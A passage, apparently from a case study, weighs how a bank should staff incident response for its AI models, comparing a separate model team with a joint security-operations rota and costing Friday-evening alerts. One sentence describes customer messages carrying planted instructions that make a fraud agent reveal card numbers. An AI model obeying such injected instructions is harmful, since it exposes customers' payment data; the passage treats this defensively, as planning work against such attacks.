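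A separate model team would understand the mortgage queue, but if it worked office hours, a fault that began at 5 p.m. on Friday would wait 64 hours for review. Staffing one seat around the clock would take about five people, who would have little to do on most nights. The team may also miss the security side of a fault. If customers' messages contained instructions that made the theft agent reveal card numbers, the team might rewrite the agent's prompt and never look for the person who sent the messages. At OpenAI, the security response in July did not draw on what a team had observed in May.

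In a joint rota, the SOC receives urgent model alerts at any hour and can stop or reverse a model by following a playbook. If the cause is unclear, it calls a model engineer who is on call at home. Suppose 20 urgent alerts arrive on Friday evenings in a year, and five are real. If the SOC reverses the model each time, the 15 unnecessary reversals cost 2,000 euros each, or 30,000 euros in total. If each real fault would otherwise do 5,000 euros of harm a day until Monday morning, the SOC prevents about 67,000 euros of harm. The arrangement is then worthwhile if the extra on-call pay is less than 37,000 euros. At 1,000 euros of harm a day, the SOC would prevent only about 13,000 euros of harm, less than the cost of the unnecessary reversals, and the bank should let the alerts wait.

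The joint rota is the best of the three for agents and for faults that cause harm quickly, and OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it decided to page researchers and security engineers together. The main weakness of a joint rota is that each team may assume the other is handling the problem. The bank should therefore name one lead for each incident, who keeps the role until handing it to another named person. The lead should have to ask both teams what they have seen before restarting a system. The rota doesn't need to cover slow changes in error rates. The model team can examine those at its weekly review and invite a SOC analyst when the pattern might be deliberate.
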